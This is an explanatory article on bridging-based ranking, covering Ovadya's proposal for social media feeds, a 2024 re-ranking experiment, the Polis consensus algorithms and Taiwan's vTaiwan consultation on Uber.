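# Bridging-based ranking in civic technology and AI

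## What bridging-based ranking is and what problem it addresses

Bridging-based ranking places posts, comments or policy proposals higher when people who usually disagree with each other both approve of them. Civic organisations use it to find common ground in public consultations. The social network X uses it to decide which user-written corrections to show beneath misleading posts, and researchers have proposed it for social media feeds and for training AI systems.

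Any service that holds more material than a person can read needs a rule for what comes first. Most large platforms rank by engagement, using software to predict which items a user will click, share, comment on or watch longest. An older rule, majority approval, puts the item with the most votes in favour first. Neither rule accounts for who approves of an item, which matters greatly when a population is split into a large camp and a small one.

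In an invented population of 100 users, 70 belong to a large camp and 30 to a small one. Post A mocks the small camp and gets 63 likes from the large camp, none from the small, and 24 angry replies. Post B proposes a compromise and gets 40 likes from the large camp and 18 from the small. Post C, the small camp's retort, gets 3 likes from the large camp, 27 from the small, and 45 angry replies.

| Post | Likes plus angry replies | Likes | Approval in large camp | Approval in small camp | Lower of the two rates |
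|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87 | 63 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 58 | 58 | 57% | 60% | 57% |
| C | 75 | 30 | 4% | 90% | 4% |

Ranking by engagement puts A first and C second because it counts an angry reply as much as a like, so it rewards provocation from either camp. Ranking by approval also puts A first, because it rewards pleasing the large camp and doesn't penalize contempt for the small one. A bridging rule that ranks items by the lower of the two camps' approval rates puts B first, although B has fewer likes than A. This rule does little for the small camp's own cause, since C scores almost as low as A. An item needs approval from both camps to rank high.

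### Three design choices

Platforms have no list of opposing camps, so the designer of a bridging system must first represent the division with a relation model, which describes who is close to whom. It can be a network of friendships or follows, or a space in which people with similar voting records sit near one another. Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, sorts participants into opinion groups according to how similar their past votes are. Community Notes, the correction system on X, places its raters along a continuum instead. Both infer the division from behaviour, so nobody has to declare a party. However, a bridging system only bridges the divisions in its model. If the model represents only left and right, the system will treat a prejudice that both sides share against a minority as common ground.

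The designer must also choose which signals count as approval. These can be votes, likes, ratings or survey answers, and a trained model can predict any of them before any user has seen the item. Other systems examine the text itself for qualities such as contempt or curiosity. Signals based on reactions have the advantage of working in any language and for video.

Exposure to the other side's posts is a less reliable signal. Chris Bail and colleagues found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. Most bridging systems therefore look for items that both sides receive well, whoever wrote them, a pattern known as diverse approval. Diverse approval is only a proxy for mutual understanding, since a kitten video also gets it.

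The last element is the formula that turns signals into a score, and the choice of formula can change which post wins. If a Post D were liked by all 70 members of the large camp and 9 of the 30 in the small one, it would beat B by 65% to 59% on the average of the two approval rates. B would win by 57% to 30% on the lower rate, and narrowly, by 0.34 to 0.30, on the product of the two. Polis multiplies the estimated agreement rates of its opinion groups, while Community Notes fits a statistical model and scores a note by the approval that shared viewpoint doesn't explain. On a feed, a designer would normally give the bridging score some weight and add it to other scores, such as relevance, so a feed can be bridging to a greater or lesser degree.

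These choices concern individual items. Assessing whether the whole system improves relations between the camps requires separate metrics. A common one is the feeling thermometer, a survey in which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings is used to measure affective polarization, the dislike of people on the other political side. One metric can improve while another worsens. In Stanford's Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a large comparison of ways to reduce political hostility, one intervention lowered partisan animosity but raised support for partisan violence.

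### The proposal for social media feeds

In *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Aviv Ovadya argues that platforms should make bridging the default for their feeds. He reasons that people can convert attention into money, status and power, so a ranking rule shapes what they produce as well as what they see. In his account, sensational and divisive material holds attention, so engagement ranking promotes it, and politicians and journalists who need an audience learn to supply it. He acknowledges that scholars disagree about how much recommendation systems cause division, and assumes only that the choice of ranking has some effect on it.

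Ovadya illustrates bridging with two parties, green and blue, and a green user named Igor. The top post in Igor's feed comes from outside his party and is the only one that members of both parties actively liked, while the most divisive post comes last. The software can rank posts this way without interpreting their content. Ovadya thinks this is important because platforms' software handles the local languages badly in many of the places where feeds do the most harm.

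Two rival reforms were popular at the time, and Ovadya finds both inadequate. The first, a chronological feed, rewards whoever posts most. Messaging services such as WhatsApp show messages chronologically, and in Kenya, India and Brazil they have had many of the same problems as engagement-ranked platforms. The second, which Francis Fukuyama and colleagues had proposed as "middleware", would let users choose a ranking system from a third party. That might serve readers well, but it would leave writers' incentives largely unchanged.

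Ovadya cites advertisers, regulators and the cost of moderation as reasons a company might adopt bridging-based ranking (Meta was paying a single moderation contractor more than $500 million a year). He expects engagement might dip at first, then recover as people come to enjoy the product more. He concedes that managers whose pay depends on short-term figures may not want to test this.

The most obvious objection is that a platform should not tilt public debate towards agreement. Ovadya answers that every ordering of posts tilts debate, including a chronological one. He is right, and so existing feeds cannot be defended as neutral, but this does not establish that bridging is the right tilt. He proposes leaving that decision to citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the affected population hears from experts and interested parties and then deliberates. He accepts that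 an assembly might choose something other than bridging.

Austin Clyde raised a harder objection in February 2022. Responding to an earlier version of the proposal, he argued that systems designed to reduce polarization could damage democracy. Ovadya's reply is his weakest. He allows that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism and calls for research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict, but he leaves the problem unsolved. A movement that begins in the small camp and angers the large one looks exactly like Post C in the data.

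### Trials on live feeds

Evidence from live feeds is recent. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that could re-rank their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers before displaying them. The analysis covers 9,386 people, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of five new ranking algorithms or to a control group that kept the platform's own ranking. The most relevant outcome here is an index of affective polarization that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in the other party.

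| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments with compassionate, curious or reasoned wording | −0.015 (0.019) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and lowers insults and moral outrage | −0.042 (0.017) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 (0.019) |
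| Diverse Approval | Replaces civic posts with ones that both parties should value | −0.011 (0.018) |
| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 news outlets | −0.044 (0.017) |
| All five together | | −0.027 (0.012) |

The pooled result is statistically significant but small, equivalent to narrowing the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points. In the United States, that gap has been widening by about 0.6 points a year. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which tested changes such as chronological feeds and fewer reshares, found no effect on polarization. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of 2.1 points after moving hostile partisan posts down people's X feeds for ten days.

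However, the pooled figure is poor evidence for bridging as defined here. Of the two algorithms with individually significant effects, one adds news and the other scores posts on their wording, regardless of who approves of them. Only Diverse Approval applies the bridging rule directly, and its effect is indistinguishable from zero.

Several limitations weaken that result as evidence against the idea. Diverse Approval used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate approval instead of collecting it from people. The model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it. A post needed at least 3 from both to qualify, and the lower score determined its priority. Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate those scores, so the result may reflect inaccurate scores rather than a flaw in the idea. The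 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to +0.02 that contains the effects of the two successful algorithms. The treatment also began late, on 5 October 2024 for X and Reddit and on 21 October for Facebook, with the final survey in mid-January.

A more basic limit is that Ovadya's argument is about what people will write once ranking rewards bridging, but an experiment on a few thousand scattered readers cannot change what writers are rewarded for. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such algorithms for everyone, because creators would adapt and because the extension did not cover mobile phones. That is reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

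The commercial results are mixed. Across all five algorithms, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it significantly reduced active time, but its effects on Facebook and Reddit were not significant.

In June 2025 X began a pilot to identify ordinary posts that people with differing views both like (Axios, *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on*, 2025). When a post received early likes, X asked selected Community Notes contributors to rate it and say what they thought of it, for instance whether it was funny or helped to unify opinion. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm. On 24 July it announced that a small, random group of contributors was taking part (The Express Tribune, *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*).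 According to Social Media Today, X also said that the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though they might help to spotlight posts in future. At that stage the pilot was gathering data for a bridging algorithm, not testing one on the feed.

### From Polis to AI

Bridging-based ranking was in use before it had a name. When Ovadya published his report, he could already point to Polis and Birdwatch (now Community Notes), neither of which used the term.

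- 2013: YourView, a non-profit Australian site, operated in the run-up to the federal election. It gave participants a credibility score that rose when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue.
- By 2018: Taiwan had used Polis in public consultations on digital policy.
- 2020: Facebook staff experimented with signals of positive interaction across diverse audiences, as leaked company documents later revealed.
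- 2021: Twitter started Birdwatch with 1,000 participants. By May 2022 the system took into account whether the people who rated a note helpful seemed to hold different perspectives.
- 2022: Ovadya made his case for bridging in feeds. In the same year Michiel Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences, which carried the aim from choosing among statements to writing them.
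- 2024: Beth Goldberg and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, drew on expert workshops to consider what AI could do for public discussion online.
- 2025: Meta ended its use of professional fact-checkers in the United States and began to test community notes with open-source technology from X.

With that last step, several very large platforms were using bridging to decide which corrections their users see. Two questions have become pressing. One is whether requiring approval from both camps makes a system harder to manipulate than a simple vote, or only changes what the manipulator has to do. A bridging system infers people's camps from their behaviour, which they can fake. Coordinated accounts might pose as opponents for a while and then agree on cue.

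It is also unclear whether bridging finds what is true or what opposed groups will accept. Organisers of a consultation on a new regulation may mainly want to know what those groups will accept. But a correction to a false claim has to be accurate, and a whole camp may not want to see an accurate one.

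## How Polis finds agreement between opinion groups

A Polis conversation starts with a prompt, such as a question about a proposed regulation, and some opening statements from the convener, the organisation that runs the consultation. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write statements of up to 140 characters, which other participants vote on either immediately or after a moderator approves them. Participants can't reply to a statement, but if they dislike it they can vote against it or write a better one. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' account of their method, explains that leaving out reply threads makes it harder for individuals to take a conversation off topic.

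Polis uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 conversations with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and few came back for a second.

### From votes to opinion groups

Polis arranges the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. People vote on only some of the statements, so many cells are empty. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It normally leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes. An invented conversation about banning cars from a city centre illustrates this, though it is far too small for real use. Polis would fill in the values in brackets.

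| | Ban private cars from the centre | A ban would ruin the shops | Buses should run later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | (+0.33) | +1 |
| Cora | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dev | −1 | +1 | (+1) |

Ben and Ana both want the ban, and Ana rejects the claim about shops. Polis still treats Ben as mildly agreeing with that claim, because it fills in his missing vote with the average of the other three.

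The next step, principal component analysis (PCA), turns the matrix into a map. It treats each row as a position in a space with one dimension per statement, then finds the line through that space along which participants are most spread out. A second line, at right angles to the first, captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. These two lines become the axes of the map. In the example, the main axis runs from Ana at one end to Cora and Dev at the other. The statement about buses has no influence on the map because everyone who voted on it agreed.

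PCA begins by subtracting each column's average from every cell in that column, which turns the filled-in cells into zeros. Ben's missing vote therefore pulls him towards the centre, and anyone with very few votes would land near the centre whatever they thought. To compensate, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the total number of statements and Cₚ is the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would have been without the correction.

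Polis then divides the map into opinion groups using k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data it needs to update the display, and then combines these into two, three, four and five groups. It chooses between the four results using the silhouette coefficient, which measures how close participants are to their own group compared with the nearest other one. A new number of groups must score best in four successive updates before Polis adopts it, so that the picture doesn't keep changing.

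K-means is an old and simple method. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, acknowledges in its documentation page *Opinion Groups* that newer techniques can find patterns k-means misses, and that no single method is right. It defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret.

### Group-informed consensus

Once the groups exist, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement. In the notation of Small and colleagues, Nₐ(g, c) is the number of people in group g who agreed with statement c, and N(g, c) is the number in that group who voted on it at all:

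Pₐ(g, c) = (1 + Nₐ(g, c)) / (2 + N(g, c))

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they stop a single early vote from producing a rate of 0% or 100%. The statement's score is the product of the estimates for all the groups:

Score(c) = Pₐ(g₁, c) × Pₐ(g₂, c) × …

Small and colleagues call this "group-aware consensus", while the term in the project's documentation is "group-informed consensus". For example, a conversation might have one group of 800 people and another of 200, with everyone voting on two statements.

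| Statement | Agreements in group of 800 | Agreements in group of 200 | Overall agreement | Estimated rates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 760 | 20 | 78% | 0.949 × 0.104 | 0.10 |
| Y | 560 | 140 | 70% | 0.700 × 0.698 | 0.49 |

X has more support overall, but Y scores about five times as high. Polis can still use X, because it also looks for statements that characterise each group. To find them, it divides a group's estimated rate by the rate among everyone else and adjusts the result for statistical confidence. In the large group, the ratio is about 9 for X and 1 for Y.

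Multiplication gives every group a near-veto. If 980 people agreed with a statement and a separate group of 20 all voted against it, the score would be 0.05. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the measure as a deliberate defence against the tyranny of the majority, and as likely to favour statements with 70–80% support in every group.

Passing also lowers the score because N includes everyone who voted agree, disagree or pass, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments*. A group in which half agree and half pass therefore gets the same estimate as one in which half agree and half disagree, although indifference is a much smaller obstacle to a policy than opposition.

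The formula is least reliable when one group has hardly seen a statement. If nobody in the small group had voted on X, its estimated rate there would be one half and its score would be 0.47, almost level with Y. Ten votes from that group, with one in favour, would bring the score down to 0.16.

### Which statement comes next

The order in which people see statements therefore affects the result. Polis picks the next statement at random, but gives some a better chance than others, according to this formula:

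Priority(c) = [Pₐ(c) × (1 − Pₚ(c)) × (1 + E(c)) × (1 + 2^(3 − N(c)/5))]²

Pₐ(c) and Pₚ(c) are the estimated rates of agreement and passing among all participants. E(c), the statement's extremity, is its distance from the centre of the map. It raises the priority of statements that divide people, since votes on those best show where a participant belongs. The last factor raises the priority of new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaches 1. Squaring the product widens these differences.

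The first few voters strongly influence how often Polis shows a statement. If the statement's extremity stayed the same, five initial agreements would multiply its priority by 2.7, five disagreements would divide it by about 13, and five passes would divide it by nearly 500. Polis can still show any accepted statement, but it may rarely show one that its first voters passed on.

The formula also favours popular statements over unpopular ones. Gelauff calculates that, at equal extremity, a statement with ten agreements has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. Routing may have contributed to that, but participants may also prefer to write things that others will like. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements equal priority. Gelauff suggests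 that comparing conversations from that period with others might show how much routing matters, but has not made the comparison.

Polis also automatically counts authors as agreeing with their own statements. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their views on 6,980 of these statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5% of cases. These predictions are rough, but some people may submit a view they reject to see how others vote on it, and the automatic agreement then puts a false vote in the matrix.

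### Weak points in the map

Missing votes are a problem in most large conversations. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) report in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that participants in Taiwan's consultation on Uber voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements. Gelauff finds that the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations where moderators admitted few new ones, but only 15% in more open conversations.

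Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. This is a fair criticism of the map, but it applies less directly to group-informed consensus, which counts only real votes. A filled-in vote can change which group a person belongs to, but not whether that person agreed. The real votes are also incomplete, because people who take part early never see later statements unless they return, and only about 8.5% of participants did so in Gelauff's data. Small and colleagues call their correction for missing votes "somewhat ad hoc" and acknowledge that routing violates its assumptions.

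The map also has only two dimensions. In the Uber consultation, the first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, leaving more than 70% off the map. Much of that may be individual quirks, but the map can also miss a real division, so that two people who disagree strongly about a third issue land on the same spot and in the same opinion group. Grossi adds that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that k-means minimises the total squared distance between participants and their group centres, which can leave some people far from their group's centre.

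An undetected division within a group can change which statement scores higher. Suppose the group of 800 consists of two camps of 400, and Y's 560 agreements come from all 400 people in one camp and 160 in the other. Another statement, W, has 68% support in both camps and in the other group. Y scores 0.49 to W's 0.46 if Polis finds only two groups, but 0.28 to W's 0.31 if it finds all three.

The number of groups Polis reports is not very stable. Each time Polis updates the map, it starts from the previous result, which saves computation but makes the outcome depend on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, with the other settings unchanged. The number of groups matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. He doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better, only that they are different,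 and it is not yet known how often the list of top-scoring statements would change. Polis also looks for at least two groups, so it will divide a population that has no real division.

The groups also depend on which statements participants submit. If they submitted 20 near-identical statements about parking, PCA would receive 20 columns that split people in the same way, and parking would look like a major division. Small and colleagues report that duplicates become more common as conversations grow. In preliminary simulations, Gelauff found that accounting for links between statements could change the groups considerably.

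Conveners have a lot of influence over the statements participants vote on. The median convener in Gelauff's data wrote 23 statements before voting opened. Moderators rejected about 45% of all statements participants submitted, although the rate in the typical conversation was lower. Removing duplicates and abuse is useful, but if a moderator removes every statement on a subject, the map won't show any division over it.

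Participants in most consultations choose to take part, so group sizes are a poor guide to the population. Group-informed consensus partly protects against this because it multiplies the groups' agreement rates rather than counting people. Once taxi drivers form an opinion group, recruiting twice as many of them gives the group no extra weight in the product, though it may shift the axes of the map. But a group that never hears about the consultation can't lower a statement's score, so statements it would have rejected can appear as common ground. Fake participants are also a concern because Polis usually identifies people by a browser cookie, so one person can count as several.

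### Bland statements and fair representation

A statement that nobody could object to gets an excellent score. In the invented conversation about cars, "Buses should run later" would rank first, although it does nothing to settle the dispute about the ban. Halpern and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested selection methods on 13 sets of Polis data. Several statements had almost universal approval, which made the task trivial, so the researchers removed every statement that more than 60% of participants supported.

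Agreement can also be specific enough to act on, as when both sides of the Uber dispute supported liability insurance. But the formula can't distinguish a useful compromise from a platitude. A vote doesn't record how much someone cares, though Small and colleagues planned to let people mark a statement as important to them. Polis also scores each statement separately, so nobody has voted on the top ten as a package.

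Halpern and colleagues apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to this problem. They treat choosing a short list of statements as electing a committee, where each statement is a candidate and each agreement is a vote for it. If the statements with the most total support are chosen, a 51% majority can fill the whole list with its favourites.

They therefore use a standard called justified representation. For a list of k statements and n participants, it requires that in every group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same statement, at least one member agrees with something on the list. With 1,000 participants and a list of five statements, the smallest group this covers is 200 people.

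A statement that the other 800 people reject can satisfy that claim. Justified representation is therefore a different goal from bridging. It suits a convener who wants a fair summary of opinion, while group-informed consensus suits one seeking common ground. Polis shows the statements that characterise each group, but Halpern and colleagues point out that its procedure doesn't guarantee justified representation.

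Missing votes make the standard hard to meet. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the software chooses in advance which statements to show, the number of participants it needs can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would then require about 2,000 times as many people. Their alternative uses earlier votes to choose what to show next. It keeps a provisional list and swaps in a new statement when that improves the list's score. Each participant's first agreement with a listed statement adds 1 to the score, their second adds 1/2, their third adds 1/3, and so on, so agreement from someone who has nothing on the list raises the score most.

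In simulations with 20 votes per participant, the best version of this method passed a test that guarantees a stronger form of justified representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular statements passed in 62% of cases, even with access to every vote. The simulations used a statistical model to fill in votes missing from the original data. A later paper, *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), aims for diversity instead, which means giving as many participants as possible at least one statement they support.

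There is some evidence that participants notice the difference. Naveen Venkat compared summaries in a randomized trial for a 2024 MIT thesis. According to Gelauff, people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

These ideas have not replaced the basic design. mySociety's *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session* lists a preview of Polis 2.0, but the engine that Gelauff describes in August 2026 still combines PCA with k-means. Two related platforms, Agora and Finland's Voxit, now calculate their groups with Red Dwarf, a separate implementation of the Polis method. Agora also lets participants choose the order in which they see statements. Gelauff recommends that conveners who use the original software run a new analysis after voting closes, when they can clean the data and choose the clustering method themselves.

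## How Taiwan used Polis in making rules

Taiwan was the first country to use Polis on a large scale in making national policy. In the spring of 2014, protesters in the Sunflower Movement occupied its parliament for 22 days because the government was rushing through a trade agreement with China. Volunteers ran discussions of the agreement in the surrounding streets and broadcast them online. Some of the volunteers belonged to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers that had been publishing more open versions of government websites since 2012.

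In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of technology policy, went to a g0v event and asked for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy. According to *vTaiwan* (Barry, 2016), she offered in return to treat the results as binding. The volunteers built vTaiwan (the "v" stands for "virtual"). Its working rule was looser than her offer, requiring the government either to adopt each point of consensus or to explain why it won't. The first version used an ordinary web forum, which needed three full-time volunteer moderators and drew only tens of people per subject. vTaiwan then switched to Polis, which had already helped conference organisers in the same community through a dispute.

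Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes the process. Anyone can propose a subject at a weekly meeting, but it goes forward only if both a government body and the volunteer facilitators take it up. The organisers publish background documents and ask the people affected who else should take part. A Polis survey then runs for about a month. Its results set the agenda for a meeting of officials, experts and affected groups, which the organisers broadcast live so that viewers can send in questions. Finally, participants and officials turn the points of rough consensus into a draft law or guideline, and the government responds.

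### The Uber consultation

By 2015 Taiwan's taxi drivers were competing with UberX, a service in which private drivers without a professional licence carried paying passengers. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who helped run the consultation and later became digital minister, has said that vTaiwan's existing process didn't work for Uber because the process had depended for its authority on every domestic stakeholder taking part and agreeing, and Uber was a foreign company. The organisers therefore narrowed the subject to private drivers charging for rides without a professional licence, leaving aside the company itself and the sharing economy. Tang says they also guaranteed that Uber, the taxi fleets, the drivers' associations and the ministries would meet for two hours to discuss whatever agenda the public produced.

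The survey ran from 15 July to 14 August 2015. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. The survey page, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, asked whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. It told participants to begin each statement with "I feel", limit it to one feeling and avoid questions. It also said the aim was to find different groups and the opinions they shared, not to count how many people held each view.

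Published participant counts range from 1,238 to more than 4,000. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, give 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Small and colleagues give close to 2,000 participants, or 1,238 after removing people who cast fewer than seven votes. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000, and g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* more than 4,000. The two higher figures may include people who opened the survey without voting. The best estimate is that nearly 2,000 people voted, about 1,240 of them enough to be included in the analysis. Only about 100 wrote statements. Moats and Tseng's totals average 27 votes per person, well above the 10.57 that Halpern and colleagues report, so the two datasets must differ in the people or statements they include.

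Participants divided mainly over Uber itself. Opponents' most characteristic statements were about public safety, lax regulation and unfair competition, while supporters praised the service and thought it sufficiently regulated. Tang recalls that both sides' statements became more moderate. After about a week, opponents were arguing that the transport ministry fined other unlicensed drivers and had a duty to fine Uber's too. Supporters were pointing out that taxi drivers in large cities had to join a fleet, whereas Uber let drivers work for several, an argument that won over some taxi drivers. An organiser's recollection is weak evidence, but it is relevant to Ovadya's claim that people write differently when they get attention for bridging divides.

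Small and colleagues found that the two groups often agreed on a general aim while disagreeing about a closely related claim.

| Both groups largely agreed | They still disagreed |
|---|---|
| Insurance and fair regulation are important | Whether Uber was already regulated enough |
| Safety is a top priority | Whether Uber's drivers were safer |
| Taxi services could improve | Whether taxi drivers have bad manners |

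One of the most widely supported statements was that the government should respond to Uber's challenge by supervising taxis better, so that taxi drivers and passengers could have the same quality of service as Uber's.

The broadcast meeting took place on 27 August, with 1,875 people attending or watching. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. The taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with UberTAXI, Uber's service for licensed taxis, on mutually acceptable terms. Taiwan Taxi Fleet, the largest operator in Taipei, promised better service in exchange for prices that could vary with demand.

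On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Barry lists four:

- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
- High-end taxis could operate through apps if they didn't undercut metered fares.
- The apps would have to show the car and driver's identity, the estimated fare and customers' ratings.
- Operators would have to report each ride to the finance ministry for tax.

These rules did not end the dispute. On 3 August the authorities were threatening to expel the company, as Toh reported in *Taiwan Says It May Order Uber to Exit the Market* (2016). In December the legislature raised the fines on Uber drivers to the highest in the world, according to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017). The government's core position was that Uber sold taxi services, which Uber refused to accept. In March 2019 Uber was still asking the transport ministry to reconsider new rules. It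 eventually entered the taxi system, and Tang describes it as a registered fleet that never charges less than the meter. Tang adds that the same law lets people in rural areas form co-operatives that use apps to carry passengers.

The survey had addressed the question at the centre of this conflict. One early statement was that Uber was a technology company that matched drivers with customers, and the moderator soon added another that it belonged to the service industry. Polis didn't settle the question, and the state imposed an answer over several years.

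### What the software did and what people did

Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups and identified the statements that both groups supported. It didn't yet use the routing formula that now influences which statements people see, so moderators had more work. They removed statements they considered unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, leaving 98 of the nearly 200 in the final analysis.

Most of the work of turning shared opinions into rules happened outside Polis. Organisers chose the question and recruited the participants. People with connections to the taxi fleets worked out with a ministry what the fleets wanted from Uber, and Tang acknowledges that they did this out of public view. Tang helped to moderate the meeting, where companies made concessions in front of an audience. Officials then decided which points to adopt. Negotiators learned from the survey that a promise on insurance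 would please both camps, but they couldn't use it to force Uber to make that promise.

Nobody ran a comparable consultation without Polis, so it's impossible to say how much the software added. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from people who built or ran the system. Small and colleagues developed Polis, and Tang co-wrote *vTaiwan*, an academic account of the Uber case, with Hsiao, Lin and colleagues.

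### Were there really two camps?

Moats and Tseng give a more independent view. They obtained votes for each day of the survey from a Polis data scientist, who recalculated the opinion groups at each stage. They then drew networks connecting participants to the statements they agreed with, and read the statements in the order people wrote them.

The recalculated data contained four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two on the third. Moats and Tseng doubt that the final division represented people's opinions well. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and might have accepted the company if it adapted to Taiwanese law. Many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance and compliance with local rules. The boundary between the groups was blurred in the networks and in Small and colleagues' own map, which shows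 a spectrum with two poles.

The organisers may have encouraged the division. They asked a question that invited a yes-or-no answer, which Small and colleagues themselves now advise against. The moderator wrote the first ten statements, including "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver", and later reworded or deleted others, including four long complaints that the government was failing to enforce the law. A shorter statement, probably the moderator's condensed version of these complaints, was that the government should suspend Uber without consulting citizens. It ended up with more disagreement than any other statement, although a less provocative summary might have drawn less.

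Moats and Tseng also suspect that showing participants two distinct groups hardened the division. The split into two groups appeared shortly before a series of statements for and against Uber as a company. But they admit the software may only have detected a polarization that was already developing. The daily groups are also reconstructions and may differ from the ones participants saw.

A larger problem is that the networks include agreements but leave out disagreements. Two people who both want insurance but disagree about everything else will look close together. Moats and Tseng acknowledge that this could hide polarization. Their study is a good reason to distrust the labels "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber", but it doesn't undermine the finding that insurance had broad support however the software divided people.

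### After Uber

In March 2016 vTaiwan took up the issue of online alcohol sales, where supporters and opponents had been deadlocked for six years. Barry reports that the process broke the deadlock in three to five months. That July, Taiwan's new premier said that all substantial national issues should go through a similar process.

g0v counted 26 vTaiwan cases by the end of February 2018 and says that 80% of them, or about 21, led to decisive government action. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) credits vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, but it appears to count every case as a law. Participedia puts the total at about thirty issues by 2021, which suggests only a handful of new ones in three years. Most of the issues concerned the digital economy. Critics of President Tsai Ing-wen's government complained that it made little use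 of vTaiwan and withdrew legislation that had resulted from the process.

The government could decline a subject at the start or reject the result at the end, as long as it gave reasons, and participants had little recourse. Participants were also self-selected, which weakened any claim that they spoke for the public. Participedia notes that they were probably better off than average, and that Polis discussions had drawn between 350 and 2,300 people. Yang and Bachmann give a figure of 200,000 participants for vTaiwan as a whole, which matches the size of its mailing list. Bertelsmann Stiftung concludes that vTaiwan and Join, a government petition platform, both depended on a culture of participation inside the civil service, and that other countries couldn't simply copy them.

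vTaiwan was still running consultations in December 2024, when it worked with the Taiwan Network Information Center on what the country should consider in regulating AI. By 17 December, 104 people had voted on Polis, which sorted them into five opinion groups. Three days later, 44 people who had signed themselves up attended a workshop in Taipei. Some had also voted online, but others hadn't. The organisers showed them the statements with the highest group-informed consensus, then used the five most divisive ones for discussion. Participants rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different views, and rated it again.

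The largest reported shift was on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, where the average rating rose from −0.17 to 0.69. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% of participants changed their rating, which must be 17 out of 32 because at most 44 people were present. Their average rating moved slightly towards disagreement, from −0.03 to −0.34. Only 30% changed their rating of a statement that the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

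Yang and Bachmann conclude that deliberation reduced polarization and built consensus, but their two indices are less informative than they look. They define each index in two ways. The reported polarization values of 0.75 and 0.95 make sense only as the standard deviation after discussion divided by the one before. By that measure, the spread of opinion fell by 25% on disclosure and 5% on the market. According to the definition printed with the results, the consensus index is 1/(1 + standard deviation), so it measures the same spread. It rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on making developers accountable for harmful content, which corresponds to a fall in the standard deviation from about 1.3 to 1.1.

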